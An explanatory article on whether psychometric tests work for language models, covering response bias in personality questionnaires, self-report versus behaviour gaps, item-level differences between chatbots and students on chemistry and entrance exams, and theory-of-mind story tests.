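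People who give a language model a personality questionnaire usually want to know whether it has a trait, or at least how it will behave, rather than which numbers it picks. Several groups of researchers have now checked whether the scores are evidence of either.

### The same answer to every question

Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. To guard against this, psychologists include reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. For extraversion, "I am extraverted" is forward-keyed and "I am introverted" is reverse-keyed. On a 1-to-5 scale, the tester flips each reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6 before averaging.

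| Test-taker | "I am extraverted" | "I am introverted" | Second answer, flipped | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Shy person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Program that always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Program that always answers 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

When half the items are reverse-keyed, a program that always gives the answer c scores (c + 6 − c) / 2 = 3, whatever c is. Many people's averages also lie near 3, the middle of the scale, so the program looks like someone of ordinary sociability. With seven forward-keyed items and three reverse-keyed ones, a program that always answers 5 would score 3.8 and one that always answers 2 would score 2.6. The two programs would seem to have different personalities, even though their answers don't depend on the questions.

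The problem doesn't show in the average, but a tester can find it by scoring the two kinds of item separately. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) defines agree bias as the average of the forward-keyed answers minus the average of the flipped ones. It is 0 for the outgoing person in the table and 4 for the program that always answers 5. The paper compares three models of the time with about a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. The people's average agree bias was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had an agree bias of 1.5, which was very unusual for a person. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of the people but within the human range.

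### Looking for five factors

When many people take a Big Five questionnaire, their answers fall into five groups, one for each trait. Someone who agrees with one statement about being sociable tends to agree with the others, but their sociability is only weakly related to how tidy or anxious they are. In a factor analysis, each item should therefore load strongly on its own trait (negatively if the item is reverse-keyed) and close to zero on the other four.

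Sühr and colleagues looked for this pattern in the same three models, using a 60-item questionnaire. Factor analysis needs test-takers who differ, but the models gave nearly the same answers every time, so they had each model play 100 characters, with descriptions such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily." None produced the five groups. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

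The researchers also measured how well a five-factor model fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable. When the language models could see their earlier answers, the fit was 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. Human answers to a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71, so the five-factor model fits people poorly too. The fit to human answers becomes roughly acceptable when the model also includes narrower traits, such as assertiveness within extraversion, and a general tendency to agree. For the language models' answers, the calculations for this fuller model did not converge on a solution.

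The character descriptions are a weak point in the experiment. The five groups appear in human data because people differ in all five traits, but a few lines about yoga and a marketing job may not show how anxious or tidy a character is. A hundred human actors given the same scripts might not have produced five clean factors either.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 people in Britain and to three GPT models, without using invented characters. Each model answered about 400 times, under varying settings for how randomly it picks its words. One questionnaire covers six broad traits, including honesty and humility, and the other covers dark traits, such as psychopathy and sadism.

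The people's answers to the first questionnaire largely fell into the expected groups. The factors for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were mostly arbitrary, and the largest consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which came from unrelated traits but were worded in the same direction. The answers to the dark questionnaire had too little in common for any factor analysis. A third model, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items every time.

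GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which would have alarmed a researcher who looked only at averages. That researcher would have missed that GPT-3.5's runs with higher psychopathy scores also had higher scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.41), while in people the two are negatively correlated (−0.57). For GPT-4 the correlation was −0.24, which has the same sign as in people and, on its own, might have been taken as evidence that the questionnaires work.

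Both studies treat runs of one model as if they were different people. If a model is more like a single person, there is no reason to expect its answers across runs to form the five personality factors.

### Separating bias from trait

Testing many models once each avoids this difficulty. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Ten of the models were commercial ones, among them versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The researchers describe each answer by

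x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the middle of the scale, θ the trait, ε random error and k the direction of the item (+1 if forward-keyed, −1 if reverse-keyed). The new term is b, a response bias that pushes all answers up or down regardless of what the item is about. Averaging over many items removes most of the error and leaves

forward-keyed average = θ + b

reverse-keyed average = 2m − θ + b

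A model's trait level is m, the midpoint of the response scale, plus half of what remains when its reverse-keyed average is subtracted from its forward-keyed average. Its bias is half the sum of the two averages, minus m. If m is 3 and a model averages 4 on forward-keyed items and 3 on reverse-keyed ones, its trait level is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and its bias is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

Under the same equations, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages is negative if test-takers differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, it was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among language models. The equations also imply that the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) / 2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, this share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

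Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items. Without those models, the correlations were weaker but all still positive. Among the 46 open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The commercial models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about double the median person's on openness and extraversion.

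Meyer and colleagues found that some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so eagerness to please can't be the whole explanation.

A large share of bias could also mean that the models hardly differ in the traits. If training had made all 56 models equally agreeable, almost any remaining difference in their answers would be bias, even though each model really was agreeable. But such models should have trait estimates well above the midpoint on agreeableness. Meyer and colleagues found that the estimates clustered near the midpoint on every trait, as would those of a program that ignores the questions.

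Bias can even make a bad questionnaire look good. Testers often judge a scale by whether its items correlate with one another. The researchers examined 29 scales and tasks, including choices between lotteries, and found that for models these correlations depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items (r = −0.95, against −0.41 in people). Where all or nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, the models' answers correlated 0.61 on average, which a psychologist would take as a sign of a strong trait. On balanced scales the correlations fell to about zero. The lottery tasks were no better than the questionnaires, because a model that tends to choose whatever is labelled B appears to seek risk if B is always the risky choice.

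### Attitude scales and reference letters

A score that mixes bias and trait in unknown proportions would still be useful for prediction if models with higher scores behaved differently. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) checked this for 17 models and three attitudes. They paired each questionnaire with a task that people might give a chatbot.

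| Attitude | Statements or questions about | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Women and their relations with men | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Differences in the use of stereotyped words |
| Racism | Black people's place in American society | Suggest neighbourhoods in ten US cities to Black and white users | Gap in the neighbourhoods' income, employment and similar measures |
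| Morality | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Share of the advice that favours each value |

The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models answered about as consistently as people when the researchers reworded the items, and the scores on different questionnaires were related as theory predicts. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (correlation 0.47), and those that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). But many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale.

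The scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with the tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so a developer who relied on the questionnaire could have picked the worse model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to score lower on racism but show a bigger gap in the neighbourhoods they suggested.

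Jung and colleagues think that training may have made models cautious about blunt statements about women or Black people, but not about requests for a letter. This would also explain why the scores on different questionnaires are consistent with each other. A model that has learned to give acceptable answers will reject sexism and racism and endorse fairness, however it behaves in other tasks.

The evidence against the questionnaires is weaker than the negative correlations suggest. The researchers could compare only 16 models on the tasks, because one didn't follow the instructions. With so few models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. The measure of sexism is also flawed, because its list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, contains "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her work" therefore counts as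 more communal than one that praises "his work". This raises every model's sexism score by an amount that depends partly on how often it uses pronouns, so the ranking is less trustworthy.

### One large component

The models' answers still show a pattern across questionnaires. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics including empathy, anxiety, values and self-esteem (*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, 2026). They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for patterns across the 45 scores. A single component explained 47.1% of the differences between models, and the next largest explained 12.0%. Someone who knows a model's scores on a few of these questionnaires can therefore guess a good deal about its scores on the rest.

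Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the Pinocchio dimension, because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have an inner life. Models that scored high on it tended to agree more with statements about feelings and bodily sensations. To test this interpretation, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human would. If models differ because some claim experiences and others don't, that instruction should bring their answers closer together, especially on statements about experience. Some of the largest reductions in disagreement were on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score built from the items where disagreement shrank correlated 0.86 with the Pinocchio dimension.

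Three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, then rated the content of 300 items. Items about inner life tended to fall at the high end of the component and socially desirable ones at the low end. But together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component. A preference for high or low numbers, which Meyer and colleagues found to be large, wasn't among the six and may account for some of the rest.

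Two models from the same company can have very different scores. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score of all, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. If the two differed on an anxiety questionnaire, the gap could come largely from one model being more likely to describe itself as having anxiety at all, rather than from a difference in how anxious they are.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also found fewer dimensions than the questionnaires are designed to measure. Across 244 models, four of the Big Five traits merged almost completely, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models made up only 3% of all the variation in scores. This is compatible with the figure of 47.1%, which is a share of the differences between models, whatever their size. Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants,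 and found that this training moved scores towards socially desirable traits.

### A questionnaire written for models

Statements such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a language model, which has never been to one. Meyer and colleagues raise this issue, asking whether the problem they found lay in the questionnaires or in the models. Perhaps models have stable dispositions, but questionnaires about parties and worries are the wrong way to find them.

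*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this reply with 300 items about model behaviors, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Five factors emerged: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They didn't match the Big Five, and they reappeared almost unchanged when Contreras split the data in half. Answers to items within each factor correlated strongly, but a five-factor model of all the answers fitted poorly, scoring about 0.65 on a fit index where 0.95 is acceptable.

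Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five qualities. If the models had described themselves accurately, the ratings should have matched their descriptions. The average correlation between the two was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For guardedness it was −0.14, even though raters distinguished models more reliably on that quality than on any other. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters found it much more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance.

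Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. For responsiveness, the tested models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A developer who used AI judges to save money might have wrongly concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked.

New items therefore didn't fix the questionnaire, and it remains doubtful whether asking models about themselves works at all, at least in this format. Contreras also described scenarios and asked the models to choose what they would do. The resulting rankings of models were almost unrelated to those from the direct statements.

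### How well do people know themselves?

People's descriptions of themselves don't match their behaviour well either. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review which found that these descriptions correlate only about 0 to 0.20 with behavioural measures of qualities such as self-control. The models' correlation of 0.09 is within that range. But the comparison slightly favours the models, because Contreras averaged each model's behaviour over 20 requests, which usually gives a better chance of finding a link than a single laboratory task does.

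Broad traits are also poor predictors of any one action. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their intentions for a specific task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and gave them the task in the same conversation. On risk-taking, giving in to group pressure and honesty about confidence, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with what they did, about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on the same tasks.

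But when the questions and the task are in the same conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it may simply stay consistent with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the two in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for group pressure but remained for implicit bias, which seems to depend less on the conversation and more on training. Giving the models a persona made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match. A result from within one conversation is therefore of limited use to someone choosing a model, who needs an answer that holds in later conversations.

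It may be better to measure a model's traits from its behavior than from its answers to a questionnaire. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives traits from records of what AI agents did in real tasks. Six stable factors separated the models, two about how they work (planful and deliberate) and four about how they write (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). This supports the second half of the reply to Meyer and colleagues, that models have lasting dispositions which human questionnaires miss. It doesn't support comparing models with people, because there are no human scores for traits such as being planful as an AI agent.

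### Which requirement failed?

Measurement invariance failed at an earlier stage for language models than it did across generations of IQ test-takers. In the IQ studies, the same factors usually appeared in each cohort, and invariance failed mainly because the intercepts were unequal. Sühr and colleagues did not go on to compare loadings or intercepts between people and models, because the models' answers didn't fit the human factors. The equation used by Meyer and colleagues helps to explain why. Two test-takers with the same θ but a different b will answer differently, and b varies far more among models, relative to θ, than it does among people.

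The questionnaire scores also failed to predict most of the behaviour that researchers checked. Jung and Contreras compared models with each other, without applying any human rule, and found that models with higher scores mostly behaved no differently from models with lower ones. An employer who fitted a new prediction line for models would therefore find almost no slope. The problem with women's grades was milder, since admission tests still predicted grades among women and only the prediction line they shared with men was wrong.

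In all these studies, the researchers rejected the usual reading of the scores by counting answers and comparing them with other answers or with behaviour. They didn't have to show that models work differently from people, so evidence about mechanisms isn't always necessary to show that a comparison is bad. The studies can't settle whether such evidence is necessary to show that a comparison is good, because no questionnaire passed these checks. They also don't show that models lack personality, which Peereboom and colleagues suggest is possible, because a questionnaire can fail to measure a personality that exists.

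Some researchers now make narrower claims about what these questionnaires show. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) still gives human questionnaires to models, but defines "personality" as a pattern of answers and denies that the results reveal traits in the human sense. This is a defensible claim about scores, but readers who remember only the title may conclude that models have such traits.

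Mechanisms might still explain why models' self-reports differ from their behaviour. Contreras suspects that training shapes how a model describes itself without making its behaviour match. Claude's explanation of how it adds fits this idea, because the model seems to have learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. A person who rates the statement "I worry about things" can presumably remember worrying, while a model may have only learned what an assistant is supposed to say.

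Examining a model's internal activity wouldn't automatically settle whether it has a personality trait. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people to one questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the correlations between human traits but exaggerated them. In the larger models trained to follow instructions, the researchers also found an orderly pattern of internal activity that matched these correlations. So a model can represent what extraverted people are like, as a novelist can, whether or not it is extraverted itself, and someone who found "extraversion" in its internal activity could easily confuse the two.

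## A chemistry test and a university entrance exam taken by students and chatbots

A model that gives every statement on a personality questionnaire the same number can look like an average person. Repeating one answer doesn't work on an exam, where answers are right or wrong. But two test-takers can still get the same total by answering different questions correctly. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences between chatbots and people.

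The researchers, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, used two multiple-choice exams. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken to prepare for their final exam. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had answered. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The researchers attached each exam as a PDF, asked for a list of final answers, and repeated this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions.

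### Similar totals, different items

Adding up the success rates on the 22 chemistry items gives an average score of 15.7 for the students and 16.8 for the chatbots. From these totals, the chatbots look like slightly better than average students. But on half of the items, the two groups' success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points:

| Item | Subject, where the paper describes it | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
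|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 60% | 92% |
| 6 | Diagrams of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | Diagrams of particles in a solution | 97% | 67% |
| 12 | What table salt consists of | 56% | 86% |
| 14 | From gas volume to mass, in several steps | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | Gas volumes and amounts of substance | 78% | 36% |
| 16 | Concentration after several changes to a solution | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | Conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |
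| 19 | Oxidation states and electron transfer | 37% | 80% |
| 20 | – | 55% | 100% |
| 22 | – | 66% | 24% |

The chatbots did better than the students on 14 items and worse on eight, but the two groups' average success rates were nearly equal. None of the six hardest items for students was among the six hardest for the chatbots. Across all 22 items, the rank correlation between the two groups' success rates was only about 0.05.

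The totals were therefore similar only because of the mix of items. Removing five items could have put either group ahead, and the test would still have looked like a chemistry test. Without items 6, 7, 14, 15 and 22, the chatbots would have averaged 86% and the students 68%. Without items 16 to 20, the students would have averaged 79% and the chatbots 73%.

If a student gets 16 items right, a teacher can be fairly confident that the student can read a diagram of a solution, because nearly all students can, but might doubt that the student can assign oxidation states. The same reasoning would mislead the teacher about a chatbot with 16 right answers, because the chatbot is better at assigning oxidation states than at reading diagrams.

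### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

To find differential item functioning, the problem with the British road sign in the driving example, testers check whether a gap on an item remains between test-takers from the two groups who have equal overall ability. They match on ability because chatbots that were better at chemistry would do better on every item, even if each item worked the same way for both groups.

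Zeinfeld and colleagues measured ability by the rest score, the number of other items a test-taker got right. They removed students whose rest scores were outside the chatbots' range, then applied two standard tests to each item.

The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts everyone into bands with similar rest scores and compares the odds of a right answer within each band. It combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

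α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each band, A students are right and B are wrong, C chatbots are right and D are wrong, and N is the total number of test-takers. Suppose 60 of 100 students and 3 of 10 chatbots answer correctly in the lower band, and 80 of 100 students and 5 of 10 chatbots do so in the upper band. N is the same in both bands and cancels out, so α = (60 × 7 + 80 × 5) / (40 × 3 + 20 × 5) ≈ 3.7. Among test-takers with similar rest scores, the students' odds of a right answer are about 3.7 times the chatbots'. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The researchers flagged an item if the difference was statistically significant and the odds were at least 1.5 times as high in one group as in the other.

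The second test fits a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds:

log odds = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

Here R is the rest score and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. β₂ measures a chatbot advantage or disadvantage that is the same at every level of ability. β₃ allows the gap to grow, shrink or change direction as ability rises. The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss a gap that changes direction, because an advantage in one ability band can cancel a disadvantage in another. For the regression test, the researchers also required the group terms to improve the fit by a minimum amount.

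The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items. Logistic regression flagged 10 on each.

All 20 items that logistic regression flagged are also on the paper's Mantel–Haenszel list, but the two lists disagree every time about whether students or chatbots had the advantage. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as a disagreement between the methods, but a labelling mistake is much more likely. On item 6, for example, the Mantel–Haenszel list shows an advantage for the chatbots, though 92% of students and 48% of chatbots answered correctly. Matching on ability could reverse this gap only if the chatbots did much worse than the students on the rest of the test, but they did slightly better. The logistic regression list agrees with the percentages for every chemistry item on it. The paper gives no percentages for the entrance exam, but if the same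 list is right there too, six of the ten flagged items favoured the chatbots.

Neither test flagged item 20, although every chatbot run in the table got it right and only 55% of students did. The reason may be technical, because the odds of a right answer are infinite for a group that makes no mistakes.

A more basic problem is that the meaning of "equal ability" is unclear here, because a student and a chatbot with the same rest score probably got different items right. Matching on rest scores makes sense when most items are sound and only a few are odd, but logistic regression flagged nearly half of the chemistry items. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical tests are based on the assumption of one main ability, and that their exams may have measured several, such as visual and algorithmic reasoning.

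### Students in place of chatbots

To measure how often the two tests raise false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen students and reran the analysis. They did this 50 times for each exam. Any item flagged in these runs was a false alarm, since both groups now came from the same population.

Logistic regression raised no false alarms on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, its false alarms were mainly on items 5, 9 and 10, each flagged in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs. More than 90% of students got these items right, and success on them was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items that correlate at least 0.20 with the score on the rest of the test. This rule excludes item 5, one of the ten flagged chemistry items.

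The Mantel–Haenszel test wrongly flagged many items, usually in one or two runs and sometimes in four or five. Zeinfeld and colleagues conclude that it is too noisy to use alone. That seems harsh, because a test with a 5% significance threshold will wrongly flag an item in two or three of 50 runs on average, and fairly often in five. Logistic regression probably looked better partly because it required a larger effect before flagging an item.

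### Six chatbots, 120 answer sheets

The replacement groups consisted of 60 different students, but the chatbot data came from six systems that each took the exam 20 times. Runs of the same model tend to repeat its mistakes. If two runs of one chatbot have a correlation of r on an item, the 120 runs contain about as much information as this number of independent test-takers:

120 / (1 + 19r)

With r = 0 the result is 120, with r = 0.5 it is about 11, and with r = 1 it is 6. The paper doesn't report r. (The success rates in its chemistry table are all multiples of 1/96, so they seem to describe only 96 of the runs.)

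A fairer check would replace the chatbots with six students and count each student 20 times. On item 22, which 66% of students got right, six random students would have a success rate of a third or less about 11% of the time, so the chatbots' 24% is weaker evidence of a general difference than it looks. The evidence is stronger for item 6, because six random students would score 50% or less on it only about 1% of the time.

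This matters only for conclusions about chatbots in general. Anyone can see how these six did on item 22 by looking at their answers.

Averages over old and new models can also mislead. The chatbots' total scores fell into two clusters, with the older models in the lower one. A success rate near 50%, as on items 6 and 14, could mean that the three older models usually failed and the three newer ones usually succeeded. The item would then show a weakness that the newer models no longer had. But on item 22, the newer models often failed too. If old and new models contributed equally many runs, the newer ones were right at most 48% of the time, even if the older ones always failed.

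The researchers reran their method on the older models alone to check that it still worked. They warn that the newer models may have seen some items in training, which would make those items look like chatbot strengths.

### What the chemistry experts noticed

Two experts then examined the chemistry items that logistic regression had flagged. One of them leads the team that analyses Israel's national chemistry exam each year.

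They found that the chatbots avoided some common student mistakes. Many students think table salt is made of atoms, but on item 12 the chatbots usually recognised that it is made of ions, which separate when the salt dissolves. Item 17 required test-takers to apply the conservation of matter to everything in an experiment, not just the piece of metal at the start. The chatbots also kept track of a solution's concentration through several changes on item 16 and correctly assigned oxidation states on item 19.

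Items 6 and 7 involved diagrams with unwritten conventions, such as leaving out the water molecules in a solution. The experts thought that students coped better because they had seen such diagrams before. Items 14 and 15 depended on careful reading. Item 14 gave the volume of one mole of gas as 25 litres, and test-takers had to realise that this didn't apply to the liquids in the same reaction. In an invented example, 50 litres of hydrogen burn to form liquid water. The hydrogen amounts to 2 moles, which produce 2 moles of water, or 36 grams, with a volume of about 36 millilitres. Someone who applied the 25 litres per mole to the water would get 50 litres.

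The experts also attributed the chatbots' failures on items 14 and 15 to the number of steps, because an early mistake spoils every step after it. But the number of steps alone can't explain the failures, since item 16 also had several and the chatbots got it right 92% of the time.

These explanations are plausible guesses. The experts knew which group had done better on each item before they explained why, and they didn't look at items where the groups performed alike, which might also contain diagrams or subtle wording. A tester could check the explanations by rewriting the items, for example by describing the diagram in words or stating that the rule applies only to gases. If the chatbots then did much better, their problem would have been with the diagram or the wording, and a low score on the original items would be weak evidence of how much chemistry they know.

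### Does difficulty carry over?

The chemistry test has too few questions to show how closely their difficulty for models matches their difficulty for people. With 22 items, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce an observed one near zero. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) used far more items, taken from the January 2026 Spanish exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It tested three versions of Claude, and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 configurations.

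Across 828 items with complete data, the share of people who answered correctly and the share of configurations that did had a rank correlation of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). High scores partly explain why the correlation was not closer to 1. All 12 configurations were correct on the same 81% of items, so those items tied for easiest and couldn't follow the human order. García-Hidalgo therefore simulated models that find the same items hard as people do but are better by a constant amount. The simulated correlation was 0.63 (likely range 0.59 to 0.66), higher than the observed one, so the models also seem to have found somewhat different items difficult.

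As on the chemistry test, the models did worse on items with images. Even when they were given the image, their odds of a right answer were about a third of their odds on other items. A model that gets 95% of the other items right would get about 86% of these right. Without the image, the odds fell to about a ninth of those on other items, or 68% right for the same model, so the text alone was often enough to find the answer.

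When the models answered wrongly, they picked people's most common wrong answer about as often as one would expect from how plausible the options were, so their mistakes weren't especially human either. They also didn't seem to rely on tricks such as choosing the longest option, which would have scored only 35%.

This question matters to testers because they usually have to try out new items on people, and asking a model would be cheaper. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items, ten models made the items look easier than they were for people. Better models can make this worse, because a model that rarely fails gives little information about what a struggling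 pupil would find hard. Models also differ less from one another than pupils do, which makes the range of difficulty look narrower.

If every item were easier for models than for students by the same amount, testers could correct for the difference and put both groups' scores on one scale. The chemistry test had large gaps in both directions, so this correction would not work there.

### What people expect after one right answer

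Most people decide whether to trust a chatbot by asking it a few questions and guessing what else it can do. Leivada (2024) uses the term "unlicensed generalizations" for conclusions about a model's overall abilities that assume success at one task shows the same thing about a model as it would about a person. Someone who saw a chatbot correctly answer item 19, which only 37% of students got right, would probably expect it to manage item 7, which 97% got right, but the chatbots did worse on item 7.

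Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people generalise from one right or wrong answer to other questions. People did this consistently enough for a computer program to predict their judgements. But the models often didn't perform as people expected. Where mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4 and other capable models of the time could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

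An invented example shows how a better model can leave people worse off. Suppose a weak model can do 60 of 100 tasks, but its failures are so obvious that people give it only 50, and it gets 48 right. A stronger model can do 85, which impresses people enough that they give it 90, and it gets 78 right. The stronger model completes 30 more tasks but makes 12 mistakes instead of two. If each mistake does more harm than three completed tasks do good, people would be better off with the weaker model until they learn which tasks not to give the stronger one.

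## False-belief stories and letter puzzles

Psychologists also draw broad conclusions from a few right answers. If a young child can say where a boy in a story will mistakenly look for his cat, they infer that the child understands that people can be wrong. Language models now answer questions about such stories correctly too, but researchers disagree about whether the same inference applies. Researchers have had a similar argument about letter puzzles.

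### Where will John look?

John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. Where will he look?

In one false-belief story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box without John seeing. To answer correctly that John will look in the basket, a child has to distinguish where the cat is from where John thinks it is. Children usually begin to manage this at about four, and psychologists count it as evidence of theory of mind. In another false-belief test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what Sam, who has only read the label, thinks is inside.

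One right answer isn't conclusive, even from a child. A child who assumed that characters in these stories are always wrong would also choose the basket. Researchers can rule this out with true-belief controls, such as a version in which John watches Mark move the cat, so he should look in the box.

### As good as a six-year-old

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave 40 false-belief tasks to several language models. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, solved 90% of them, about as many as seven-year-olds do. GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that models might have acquired something like theory of mind as a by-product of learning language.

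After other researchers criticised the tasks, Kosinski rewrote them and added three true-belief controls to each. He also added a reversed version of every story, with the cat going from the box to the basket. To solve one task, a model now had to answer all 16 questions about eight stories correctly. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), davinci-003's score fell to 60% because of the rewriting and to 20% once the controls also counted. It could often say that a character was mistaken, but was much worse at recognising when a character wasn't. GPT-4's score fell only to 75%, which Kosinski compares with the performance of six-year-olds.

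The children's figure comes from a review of 178 earlier studies, which typically scored answers less strictly. Each of Kosinski's tasks required 16 correct answers, so a system that got each question right 98% of the time would solve only 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶), if its errors were independent. The comparison may therefore have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) collected their own data from 1,907 people. People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all answered the false-belief stories almost perfectly, including newly written ones. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and hints.

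### The see-through bag

Ullman had meanwhile changed two of Kosinski's original stories in eight small ways and given them to davinci-003. Four of the changes show the pattern:

| Change to the story | What the character should think | Model's answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | It contains popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | Nothing that depends on the label | Chocolate (98%) |
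| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | It contains popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | Basket (99%) |

Ullman concluded that the model probably hadn't learned anything like theory of mind. Kosinski replied that a few failures picked by a critic can't show how often a model fails. He added that a model might fail the first story because it doesn't understand transparency, just as poor children have failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was.

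The first reply is right about success rates, but Ullman was arguing about whether the model had a general method, and a few well-chosen failures can be strong evidence against that. Single examples can still mislead. Ullman at first reported another wrong answer about the transparent bag, but the model answered correctly once an accidental double space was removed from the story. The extra failure therefore doesn't show that the model can't track Sam's beliefs, though its sensitivity to spacing gives some reason to doubt its correct answers too.

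Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested Kosinski's second reply. In one of their 14 stories, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The researchers added a few words at a time and recorded how often GPT-4 was right:

| Words added to the story | GPT-4 correct |
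|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| Anna looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| Anna looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| Anna looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

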